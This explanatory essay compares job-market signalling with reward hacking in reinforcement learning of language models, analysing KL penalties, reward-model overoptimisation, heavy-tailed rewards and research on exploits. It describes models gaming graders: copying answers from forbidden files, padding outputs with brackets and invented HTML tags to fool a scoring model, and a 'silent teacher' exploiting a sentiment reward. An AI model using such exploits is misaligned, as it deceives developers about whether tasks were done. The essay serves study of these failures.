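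*Labor Market Signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on cover letters for entry-level jobs. In the first, 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote to one of four large companies, and a randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. The companies' recruiters, who didn't know about the experiment, rated this group's letters 0.22 standard deviations higher than the others. The evidence for an average improvement is fairly weak (significant only at the 10% level), but the gain was largest among the weakest letters, as on Freelancer.com.

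The better letters didn't make recruiters more interested in interviewing the applicants. ChatGPT mainly improved the opening and closing paragraphs, while recruiters cared most about clarity and why the applicant wanted the job. Students asked ChatGPT to help explain their motivation, but it made no clear difference. So part of the letter remained hard to fake, at least with GPT-3.5, the free version in spring 2024. The result may not hold for current models, which are far more capable.

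In the second experiment, 401 recruiters rated letters from the first. Some had to guess which letters ChatGPT had helped with, and they were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Others knew which letters applicants had written without help, and they rated the best of those higher than the recruiters who had to guess did. Recruiters valued knowing how an applicant had produced a letter, but they couldn't tell from reading it.

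Abbas Nejad and colleagues also used their results in a model of how workers and companies find each other. In the model, AI reduces total output by at most 0.8%, when about 80% of applicants use it, and the loss disappears if everyone does. It disappears because the model assumes that AI improves letters in a known way and never changes their ranking. If all applicants use AI, employers can then work out from each letter what the applicant would have written alone. They couldn't do this if a tool gave good and bad applicants exactly the same letter.

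### Who gains most from the tool?

Cheap writing can also make applicants easier to tell apart. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model the quality of an application as a sum:

quality = effort + expertise + gain from AI + noise.

In the model's equilibrium everyone puts in the same effort, so applications differ only in the other three terms. The evaluator sees the total of these terms and wants to know the expertise. If the gain from AI is unrelated to expertise, it acts as extra noise and makes screening less accurate. If experts gain much more than novices, AI widens the gap between them and screening improves. Screening could also improve if novices gained so much more than experts that the worst applications came from experts, but Cowgill and colleagues consider this unlikely.

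AI improves accuracy only if the covariance between expertise and the gain from AI lies outside a certain range around zero. The covariance is positive when experts tend to gain more, but it isn't enough for them to gain slightly more. In the paper's illustration, expertise and noise each have a variance of 1 and the gain from AI has a variance of 2, so the correlation between expertise and gain has to exceed about 0.44 for AI to improve accuracy.

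To estimate the covariance, the researchers recruited 343 people to write pitches for jobs or start-up ideas, both in a field where they had experience and in one where they had none. Each person wrote first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience judged how likely each writer was to have relevant experience, knowing which pitches ChatGPT had helped with.

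Screening errors rose by 4% to 9% on the measures highlighted in the paper, though the plain average of the squared errors hardly changed. Evaluators rated the ChatGPT pitches as better written, but on average they put the chance that the writer was experienced at 45% with or without ChatGPT. When writers had used ChatGPT, evaluators had more trouble telling which of them were experienced, and were willing to pay about $2 more per pitch for an outside check.

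Overall, novices gained slightly more than experts, but the covariance that Cowgill and colleagues estimated, −0.012, is not clearly different from zero. It was −0.034 for writers from English-speaking countries and +0.056 for writers from elsewhere. ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors for the first group and reduced them by about as much for the second. This difference may be because people with weaker English need to know a field's vocabulary to get good results from the tool. The evidence for the reversal is only suggestive, because a second measure of accuracy, based on how uncertain the evaluators were, showed no clear difference between the groups.

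Test design may also matter. In a podcast interview with Benzell and Fradkin, also called *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill suggested that AI often helps weak candidates most because many tests have a maximum score that strong candidates nearly reach without it. A task with a higher maximum might let experts outperform the others again.

### The same information for more work

Applicants may spend more to show their ability even when employers can still tell who is able. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models a company that sells writing help to applicants of high and low ability. The help makes writing cheaper for both groups but narrows the difference between their costs, as in the third row of the table above. In that row, the employer has to ask for 20 units instead of four, and able applicants spend $80 instead of $40, although each unit is cheaper than before.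 The employer still identifies every able applicant, so checking the accuracy of hiring would not reveal a problem.

The signal can also fail in this model even when able applicants still have lower costs. Less able applicants save more by using AI, so they may buy it while able applicants still write by hand. Improving a letter then costs the less able applicants less, so a slightly better letter doesn't show that its sender is more able. Able applicants could stand out only by writing a much better one. If that costs more than they would gain, both groups may send the same letter.

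Employers can ask for evidence that AI is less able to supply, such as a supervised work trial. Vaccari shows that requiring more of this evidence can leave employers less informed. When applications reveal ability, the AI company's customers are the able applicants. Longer trials reduce the amount of writing these applicants need help with, so the company may earn more by setting its prices for less able applicants and making them hard to tell apart from able ones. This result depends on a single seller with the power to set prices. If several companies sell the same finished tool, competition brings the price down to the cost of running it, and applications reveal ability fully. An evaluator who grades a model directly usually faces no such seller, so the result is a weak reason to avoid verification there.

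### Two models that give the same answer

Spence's condition applies to AI models with little change. Suppose a grader checks only the final answer to a maths problem. One model solves the problem, and another copies the answer from a file it was not supposed to open. Both print the same number at the same cost, so the grader can't tell them apart. Charging more for each word of output wouldn't help, because both would pay the same charge. An answer is uninformative whenever printing it costs the same for a model that did the task as intended as for one that gamed it, even if that cost is above zero.

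Asking for more output helps only if the extra part is easier to produce for a model that did the work than for one that didn't. A page of reasoning might help, if inventing a convincing page is harder than reporting real steps, but a page of padding would not. Copying an answer may also take much less work than finding it, and then a penalty on work would fall mainly on the honest model.

The comparison with hiring is limited because a model's output, unlike a cover letter, is often what the evaluator wants. If a proof is correct, it hardly matters how the model found it. Spence's problem arises when the output is a proxy for something else, as when passing a few tests is taken as evidence that a program works, or good behaviour in a safety test as evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

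Applicants also want to save time, while a model may not limit how much it writes unless it has been trained to. The studies are about people using writing tools, mostly early ones, so they provide little evidence about how often AI models game their own tests.

Employers on Freelancer.com began giving less weight to tailored letters within a month of the tool's launch. A fixed grading program in a training run, however, keeps giving the full reward for an exploit until its developers notice and change the program.

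## Does a KL penalty put a price on gaming?

Even if a grader keeps rewarding an exploit, developers can make the exploit less attractive by changing the rest of the training objective. The KL penalty is meant to do this. With a policy π, a reference model π_ref and a reward r, training with the penalty tries to maximise

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over the policy's outputs. Contestant in Hardt and colleagues' game maximises f(y) − c(x, y). The reward corresponds to the verdict and the penalty to the manipulation cost.

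In some ways a KL penalty suits AI models better than one based on effort would. It depends on how rarely the reference model would give an answer, however easy that answer is to write. It also applies to exploits that developers haven't thought of or don't recognise. Developers set the penalty's strength, β, themselves, whereas a school has no control over the price of books. And many exploits are strange, so a reference model trained mostly on ordinary text should rarely produce them.

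### How much does an exploit cost?

The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive and interpret. For every output y, let

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

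If we put this into the objective in place of the reward, the terms containing π_ref cancel, which leaves

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and β sets how much the evidence counts. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on whatever output scores highest, however odd that output is. With the penalty, an output that is very unlikely under the reference model needs a high reward to become common.

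Suppose the reference model uses a certain exploit with probability p, counting every way of wording it. A policy that always uses the exploit has a KL divergence of at least log(1/p), so it pays

β · log(1/p).

Gaming therefore dominates once its extra reward is larger than about that amount.

Take an exploit that the reference model would use once in a million attempts, and suppose it earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. Always using it costs 13.8 nats. At β = 0.1 that comes to 1.38, which is more than the exploit earns. At β = 0.05 it comes to 0.69, which is less. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a formula for the share of outputs that earn the reward under the best policy:

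share = p·exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p·exp(1/β)).

The table applies it to three exploits.

| How often the reference model games | KL cost of always gaming | Share gaming at β = 0.1 | At β = 0.05 | At β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in ten | 2.3 nats | 99.96% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Once in a million | 13.8 nats | about 2% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |
| Once in a trillion | 27.6 nats | almost none | 0.05% | 99.7% |

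A one-in-a-trillion exploit incurs only twice the KL penalty of a one-in-a-million exploit, because the penalty grows with the logarithm of the exploit's rarity. Lowering β from 0.05 to 0.03 is enough for even the one-in-a-trillion exploit to dominate the trained model's outputs. If the reference model already games one time in ten, neither value of β offers much protection.

The result at β = 0.1 also differs from Hardt and colleagues' game, where Contestant would never accept a cost of 1.38 to gain 1. Here the best policy does game, in about 2% of its outputs, more than 20,000 times as often as the reference model. It does so because the penalty on an output depends on how much more often the policy gives it than the reference model does, so occasional gaming adds little penalty. Gaming 2% of the time incurs a total penalty of 0.019 and earns 0.022. As long as an exploit earns anything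 extra, the best policy will use it more often than the reference model did. A KL penalty can therefore limit how common gaming becomes, but it never makes gaming unprofitable altogether.

Developers also can't easily know how strict a given β will be. Dymetman calculates that for 90% of outputs to earn the reward, β would have to be 0.23 if the reference model earns it 10% of the time and 0.45 if it earns it half the time. A developer who uses one β for thousands of different tasks is therefore setting a different limit on each, and for an exploit that nobody has noticed, no one knows how often the reference model uses it.

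### Honest answers pay too

In the market for cover letters, a signal was informative only if it was easier for able applicants to send than for others. The KL penalty has no such difference built in. It penalizes an answer more if the reference model would rarely have given it, whether the answer is an exploit or a brilliant proof. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the same point about graders that accept some wrong answers: the penalty depends on the policy and the reference model but not on which answers are correct. The penalty keeps gaming rare only if the reference model rarely games and the policy stays very close to it. By Dymetman's formula, a policy within one nat of the reference model can still use the one-in-a-million exploit in about 9.5% of its outputs.

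If an exploit and an honest solution earn the same reward, the penalty keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model, because the formula for π* multiplies both by the same factor. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from this known result. The best policy gives rewarded answers more often than the reference model did, but the proportion of exploits among them doesn't change.

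How good this is depends on how hard the task is. Suppose the reference model solves a fairly easy problem honestly once in a thousand attempts and games it once in a million. After ideal training, about one rewarded answer in a thousand is an exploit, whatever the value of β. On a harder problem, the reference model might game just as often but find an honest solution only once in a billion attempts. About 999 in a thousand rewarded answers would then be exploits, again whatever the value of β. Developers could raise β until the exploit became rare, but the honest solution would still be a thousand times rarer.

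A learned reward model may also score the exploit higher than the honest solution. If it scores the exploit 0.5 higher, then at β = 0.05 the odds of the exploit over the honest solution rise by a factor of about 22,000. On the easier problem, where honest solutions started out a thousand times as common, exploits would end up about 22 times as common.

This describes the best possible policy, which real training may not reach. Li and colleagues tested this with a very small model that learned to multiply single digits. On each of 64 problems, the grader accepted the correct answer and one specific wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers, and a perfect filter would have kept them at 13%. When each problem had its own wrong answer, their share fell to 2.5%. When all the problems accepted the same wrong answer, their share averaged 16%,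 which is not clearly different from 13%. But at three times the learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points, and it rose in all ten runs.

This happens because all the problems share the same network. When the grader rewards a wrong answer on one problem, training tends to make that answer more likely on the others too, and a rejection makes it less likely on all of them. An exploit that works on many tasks can spread much further than we would expect from the filter result, while one that works on a single task may disappear. This was a toy model with a hundred possible answers, so we can't infer much about large models from the percentages.

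Dymetman describes another way training can miss the ideal policy. Real networks can't represent every probability distribution, and when β is small, training may settle on a few rewarded outputs that are easy to represent. In a toy example with nine rewarded sequences, a restricted model trained at β = 0.1 put 97% of its probability on one of them. If the easiest rewarded output to learn were an exploit, the same process could favour it even where honest solutions were originally more common.

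### What happens to the true reward?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known test of the KL penalty. It examines how much quality a policy gains or loses as it is trained to score highly on an imperfect reward model. Asking people to judge quality throughout training would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used those labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Finally, they trained policies from the GPT-3 family against the proxies and tracked the gold score during training.

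The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept improving. In runs without a penalty, it followed a curve of the form

gold score = d(a − b·log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The constant a describes the early gains, and b describes how strongly further training works against them. On this curve the gold score peaks at about 14% of the KL divergence at which the policy would be no better than when it started.

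Gao and colleagues then repeated the training with KL penalties of different sizes. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, which they describe as "akin to early stopping". The penalised policies had higher proxy scores at the same KL divergence, so the gap between the proxy and gold scores was larger. Using a bigger proxy reward model did improve the curve, because b fell steadily as the proxy grew.

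This is roughly what one would expect of a penalty that doesn't depend on honesty. The penalty can stop training near the peak if the developers choose β well, but it doesn't direct the policy towards better answers. Gao and colleagues warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to their training settings. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model actively, and said that the curves might not hold for models that could, a warning that matters much more for the models of 2026.

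Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the same kind of gold reward model to study summaries of Reddit posts. They compared a fixed KL penalty with one whose reference model they periodically replaced with the current policy. These resets gave clearly better results for three of four models and similar results for the fourth. In the largest improvement, the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to an existing reference summary rose from 54% to 70%. For one of the models, they tried a range of fixed penalties, and none matched the resets. These results suggest that KL divergence alone doesn't determine the gold score once the training method changes, although the experiment doesn't directly repeat Gao and colleagues' work, which compared fixed penalties with each other.

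Ackermann and colleagues also measured what happens without any penalty. They trained two small Qwen models on grade-school maths problems. In some runs a program checked the answers and their format, and in others a language model that had seen the correct answer gave a score from 1 to 5. The table shows the models' accuracy on test problems.

| Training | Checked by program, 0.5B model | Checked by program, 1.5B model | Scored by language model, 0.5B model | Scored by language model, 1.5B model |
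|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The last column is the best evidence here that the penalty can deter gaming. Without the penalty, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%; with it, accuracy rose to 55.5%. The policies had learned to fool the language model that scored them, for example by adding large numbers of brackets and invented HTML tags. When a program checked the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and barely changed the larger model's.

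These results are compatible with Gao and colleagues' view of the penalty as early stopping. In the smaller model's unpenalised run, true accuracy peaked early and then declined, so a developer able to measure it could have stopped there. Developers usually can't measure it, which is why they rely on a proxy, so a penalty that stops training at roughly the right point is useful. But gradient regularisation, which steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward, did better than the penalty in all four columns without tying the policy to the reference model. The models were small, and only the 0.5B figures are averages over several runs.

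### Do developers still use the penalty?

Whether a KL penalty discourages gaming depends on the kind of training. Developers who use a learned reward model still typically include the penalty, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Since 2025, though, several published methods for training reasoning models have set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero, which removes this deterrent to gaming.

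*DAPO* argues that the KL penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a learned reward model is accurate only for outputs similar to those it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy near them. A program that checks answers applies the same rule to every output, so the paper sees no need for the policy to stay close. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computing time used by the reference model, and might improve performance. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the penalty, and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also leaves it out.

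Liu and colleagues' argument covers graders that become less accurate as outputs become more unusual, but not graders that have loopholes from the start. Li and colleagues list several examples of the second kind, including test suites that accept programs which pass only the visible tests, and answer checkers that reward a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning. If β is zero, nothing in the training objective penalizes exploiting such a loophole, so the only remaining obstacle is that training has to find it.

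Other developers have kept the penalty. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which trains a range of open models to reason, includes it in its objective. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says that REINFORCE++ and the method behind the Kimi models also use it. Ackermann and colleagues say that Kimi's developers kept it to make training more stable, while the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo left it out. These papers don't show what the leading companies do now. DAPO's developers complained in 2025 that key training details of the best reasoning models were secret.

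Even when training includes a KL penalty, the penalty may be too small to matter. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) used GRPO, a common training algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. The paper gives GRPO's original default penalty weight as β = 0.04 but mainly used 0.001. Always using the one-in-a-million exploit would incur a penalty of 0.55 at β = 0.04, but only 0.014 at β = 0.001. For the penalty to reach 1 at the lower weight, the reference model's probability of using the exploit would have to be about one in 10⁴³⁴. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation, which at least doubles the difference between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1, making the penalty even smaller by comparison.

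The measured effects of reducing or removing the penalty are mostly small. On satellite images, the model trained at 0.001 did better on three of four measures than the one trained at 0.04, by at most 2.4 points. The larger penalty also made training less stable, and the model spent a long period writing lengthy, often nonsensical answers. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to translation, found that answers grew longer without the penalty, but most of the improvement in quality came before the answers lengthened. DAPO scored much higher than its baseline on a maths competition, but the published breakdown doesn't isolate the effect of removing the penalty. These comparisons measure performance, so they don't show how much gaming the penalty would have prevented.

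*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) studies models that learn to follow instructions a program can check. It compares a standard training method, with a KL penalty weight of β = 0.001, with a method that uses the reference model to calibrate the reward itself. The second method still reduced reward hacking when β was zero. A reference model can therefore help reduce gaming without a KL penalty, if developers use it to improve what they reward.

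A third option is to keep the penalty but update the reference model during training. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) do this in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* while training models to reason more briefly. In theory, updating the reference gradually weakens the penalty on gaming. Each new round starts from a policy that already games more than the last one did, so further gaming differs less from the reference. Ackermann and colleagues show that, for an ideal policy, i rounds of training with penalty β have the same result as one round with penalty β/i. Qu and colleagues prove a similar result for a policy that uses its own previous version as the reference at every step. After enough steps, the policy simply maximises the reward.

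With the one-in-a-million exploit and β = 0.1, an ideal policy would game about 2% of the time after the first round and 99.8% of the time after the second. But in Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation experiments, resetting the reference model improved the gold score, while lowering a fixed β did not. They attribute the improvement to how resets changed the course of training, which tended to settle in regions where the reward model was more accurate. If they are right, the resets did not help by increasing the penalty for gaming.

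## When can a model game cheaply despite a KL penalty?

If an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model, a model that uses it every time incurs a KL penalty of 13.8 nats. The model can avoid most of that penalty if a single output earns so much reward that the model needs to produce it only once in a hundred thousand attempts. The penalty is also lower if the reference model assigns the exploit a much higher probability than the people it learned from would, because nothing in its training data rules the exploit out. Two papers from 2024 prove theorems about these cases, one for each.

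### A rare output with a huge reward

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as

U = V + X,

where V is the true quality of an output and X is the reward model's error. Their results depend on how quickly very high rewards become rare. Let F(t) be the probability that an output of the reference model earns more than t. The rewards have a heavy tail if

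e^(st) · F(t) → ∞ for every s > 0,

which means that F(t) shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are a familiar example. A light tail, such as that of a bell curve, shrinks at least as fast as some exponential.

The paper's first four theorems are:

- Theorem 1: if a reference distribution of rewards has a heavy tail, there is another distribution whose mean is as high as you like and whose KL divergence from the reference is as small as you like.
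- Theorem 2: if the tail is light, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the mean, and the gain over the reference goes to zero as the divergence does.
- Theorem 3: Theorem 1 also holds for language models. If the reference model's rewards have a heavy tail with a finite mean, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.
- Theorem 4: if V and X both have light tails and are independent, and V has no upper limit, the average quality of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty coefficient β goes to zero.

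To prove Theorem 1, Kwa and colleagues take all outputs with a reward above some high value t, raise their total probability to c/t, and make everything else slightly less likely. The mean reward then rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / F(t) ).

As t grows, the first factor shrinks and the logarithm grows. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL penalty goes to zero.

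Suppose a policy raises its mean reward by about 10 by giving outputs with rewards near t a probability of 10/t. If t is one million, that probability is one in 100,000. If the reference model's tail falls as 1/t², it gives those outputs a probability of one in a trillion, and the KL divergence is about 0.00001 × log(10,000,000), or 0.00016 nats. If the tail falls as exp(−t), the logarithm is about a million and the KL divergence is about 10 nats. The table repeats the calculation for other values of t.

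| Reward t | Share of outputs that earn it | Cost if tail falls as 1/t² | Cost if tail falls as exp(−t) | Cost for a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.09 nats | about 10 nats | about 5,000 nats |
| 1 million | 0.001% | 0.00016 nats | about 10 nats | about 5 million nats |
| 1 billion | 0.000001% | 0.0000002 nats | about 10 nats | about 5 billion nats |

With a light tail, spreading the increase in reward over many outputs takes less KL divergence than concentrating it in a few. Raising the mean by 10 requires at least 7.6 nats for an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and at least 50 nats for a standard normal distribution. With a heavy tail there is no such minimum. No penalty weight β is large enough to prevent gaming, because the policy can always gain more reward with almost no extra penalty.

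In the million-point example, 99,999 outputs in 100,000 are about as good as before, so the developer sees the average reward rise by 10 while average quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The name slightly overstates the result, since the policy is no worse than the reference model unless the rare output is itself harmful.

The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues point out that many other kinds of policy also score well, and that which kind training produces depends on the training dynamics. They think it more likely that reward and KL divergence will both grow, possibly along with quality.

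Developers can avoid the theorem by using bounded rewards. A program that returns only 1 or −1 can't give a million points, so a policy has to use an exploit often to gain much from it. Technically, every reward model with a finite context is bounded, because it can read only finitely many texts, but in practice its largest rewards may still be big enough for rare exploits to gain much. The limit has to apply to each reward. If developers cap only the average, a policy can reach the cap with a few enormous rewards and otherwise stay close to the reference model. Capping rewards can also distort them. If a large loss and a ruinous one both get the minimum reward, a trading agent has no incentive to prefer the large loss.

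### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts that Llama 7B-chat wrote. The rewards looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama's probability of writing it was about e^(−1340). A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise its average reward by only about 0.02. The exploit in the theorem gains far more reward with far less divergence.

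But we can learn little from 16,000 samples about outputs that the reference model produces once in a trillion attempts, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Tail estimates are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the tails of toxicity scores for text from four language models. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model seemed to make its tail much heavier, raising the estimated index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. All four models seemed to have heavy tails, but the tails looked light once Zhou accounted for the scores' upper limit of 1. Zhou studied toxicity scores rather than rewards, but the same mistakes are possible with reward models.

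*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated reward tails for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found that they ranged from light to heavy. But the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and "heavy" here means that many responses score close to the maximum. The result shows that tails differ a lot between prompts, but not that any prompt meets the condition in Theorem 1.

The best evidence of heavier tails comes from deliberate attacks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But they also trained a small Qwen model to attack a Skywork reward model by passing it token IDs directly, without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the highest rewards became more extreme than a bell curve would predict. The target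 reward kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. The setup is artificial, and the outputs came from a policy already trained to attack, whereas Theorem 3 is about the reference model's outputs. So the experiment shows that training can find unusually high rewards despite a KL penalty, but not that the reference model produces such high-reward outputs often enough for the theorem to apply.

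### Light tails are not enough

Even if the tails are light, Theorem 4 needs the errors to be independent of quality. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probability of each output by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, and training favours good outputs just as strongly as it would with a perfect reward model. (For this to work at every β, the tails have to be thinner than exponential. With an exponential tail and a small enough β, the reward outgrows the penalty and no best policy exists.)

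Kwa and colleagues think that real errors violate this assumption, and they give an example in which a much weaker assumption fails. Quality follows a standard bell curve. Outputs with a quality between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The reward is then right on average at every level of quality. But very high scores come almost entirely from outputs in that middle range with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores never raises average quality above 1. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because most outputs that pass a very high cutoff have a quality near the top of the middle range. If every output had errors with that standard deviation, expected quality would be a fifth of the score, so it would keep rising as the score rose.

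This kind of dependence could explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall as training continued, even though the open reward models Kwa and colleagues tested look light-tailed. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study a similar problem in best-of-n sampling, where a model writes n answers and a reward model picks one. They assume that the rewards of correct and incorrect answers follow two separate bell curves, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, a larger n helps at first and then hurts. The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at about

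n = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

If correct answers score 2 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5, that happens at about 3,000 answers. Picking the best of 3,000 moves a policy only about 7 nats from the reference model.

With the same two curves, a KL penalty in reinforcement learning can fail to keep gaming rare, even though both tails are light. Suppose the reference model is right half the time. At β = 0.5, the best policy gives about 4.5 correct answers for every incorrect one, but at β = 0.2 it gives about 280 incorrect answers for every correct one.

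*Whether or Where?* (2026) examines the top scores given by 13 learned reward models on five tasks. On a programming benchmark, wrong answers with top scores tended to look polished rather than malformed. Their effect on accuracy depended on which model wrote the answers. With one reward model, accuracy at 32 samples was about 1 point below its peak for answers by Llama 3 8B and about 18 points below for answers by Claude 3 Haiku. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise argues that a proxy's accuracy among the best responses matters more than its overall accuracy.

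Theorists disagree somewhat about how much dependence matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the gap between goal and measure determines whether over-optimising the measure is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. This is hard to reconcile with the examples above, and the kinds of dependence each paper allows may explain the difference.

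### A predictor that cannot rule out simple behaviour

Developers hope the reference model will rarely use an exploit, because the people it imitates rarely do. But Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that even if the reference model were an ideal imitator, some exploits would incur only a small KL penalty.

In this model, people the developers trust choose an agent's first actions, and a predictor learns from those actions to predict what the people would do next. The predictor considers every computable hypothesis about their behaviour, halving a hypothesis's initial weight for every extra bit in its program. This is Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that no real computer can run. A reinforcement learning agent then takes over and tries to maximise a utility, such as its total reward, while staying close to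 the predictor in KL divergence.

Theorem 1 of this paper concerns the moment when something happens for the first time. From then on, some policy can get as close as you like to the highest expected utility available. Its KL divergence from the predictor, added up over the rest of the agent's life, is less than a fixed multiple of

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ).

Each K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something:

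- K(U) is for the utility function. If utility is just the sum of the rewards, this program is very short.
- K(E) is for recognising the new event E, so it is small when the event is easy to describe.
- K(vξ) is for a single number, the target value v multiplied by the probability ξ that the predictor gave to everything that has happened so far. The policy in the proof needs this number to search for a plan worth more than v. Cohen and colleagues admit that the term is hard to interpret, but v can be adjusted to make the number simpler.
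- d is a constant for the remaining code, which consists of a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. It doesn't depend on the event, on when it happens or on how long the agent lives.

The bound does not depend on how safely the trusted people behave. For any hypothesis about them, we can construct a second one that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. Since E has never happened, both fit the data equally well. The second hypothesis needs a longer program, but only by the number of bits in the sum above. If that number is b, the second hypothesis has at least 2^(−b) of the original's weight in the predictor, and switching to its behaviour adds at most b · log 2 nats to the KL divergence.

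Suppose the extra code takes up a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. The switch could then require up to about 5,500 nats of KL divergence, far more than any developer would allow for a single answer. But an agent allowed 10 nats per task could make the switch after about 550 tasks if its unused allowance carried over.

More training data hardly helps. The bound depends on the amount of data only because simple events are more likely to have already happened when there is more data. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions no matter how much driving their developers record.

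The argument depends on several conditions that real systems may not meet. The agent has to find the policy that the theorem proves exists, and near-maximal reward has to be bad for people. Real language models are also not Solomonoff predictors, and they might, rightly or wrongly, assign strange behaviour a lower probability than an ideal reasoner would.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether any of this happens in practice. The reference model was the base version of Mixtral, an open language model. An agent trained by reinforcement learning played a teacher, and the base model played the student. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on a small sentiment classifier's score of how positive the reply was. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, and the agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode.

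With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned 0.5 because it counted as neutral. Empty exchanges are short, so many fit into one episode, and the teacher switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or force every reply to be empty, but it still used most of that budget to move towards silence.

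Nearly all of the agent's KL divergence came from the first few turns. If the reference model had given silence a probability of 1% at every turn, fifty silent turns would have added 230 nats. But a language model predicts each turn from the ones before it, so after a few silent turns Mixtral itself gave more silence a high probability, and staying silent added almost nothing. With a total budget of 10 nats, silence was about as common in longer episodes as in shorter ones, and with 20 nats it was more common in the longer ones. An agent's behaviour can therefore change completely while its average KL divergence per token stays low, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total.

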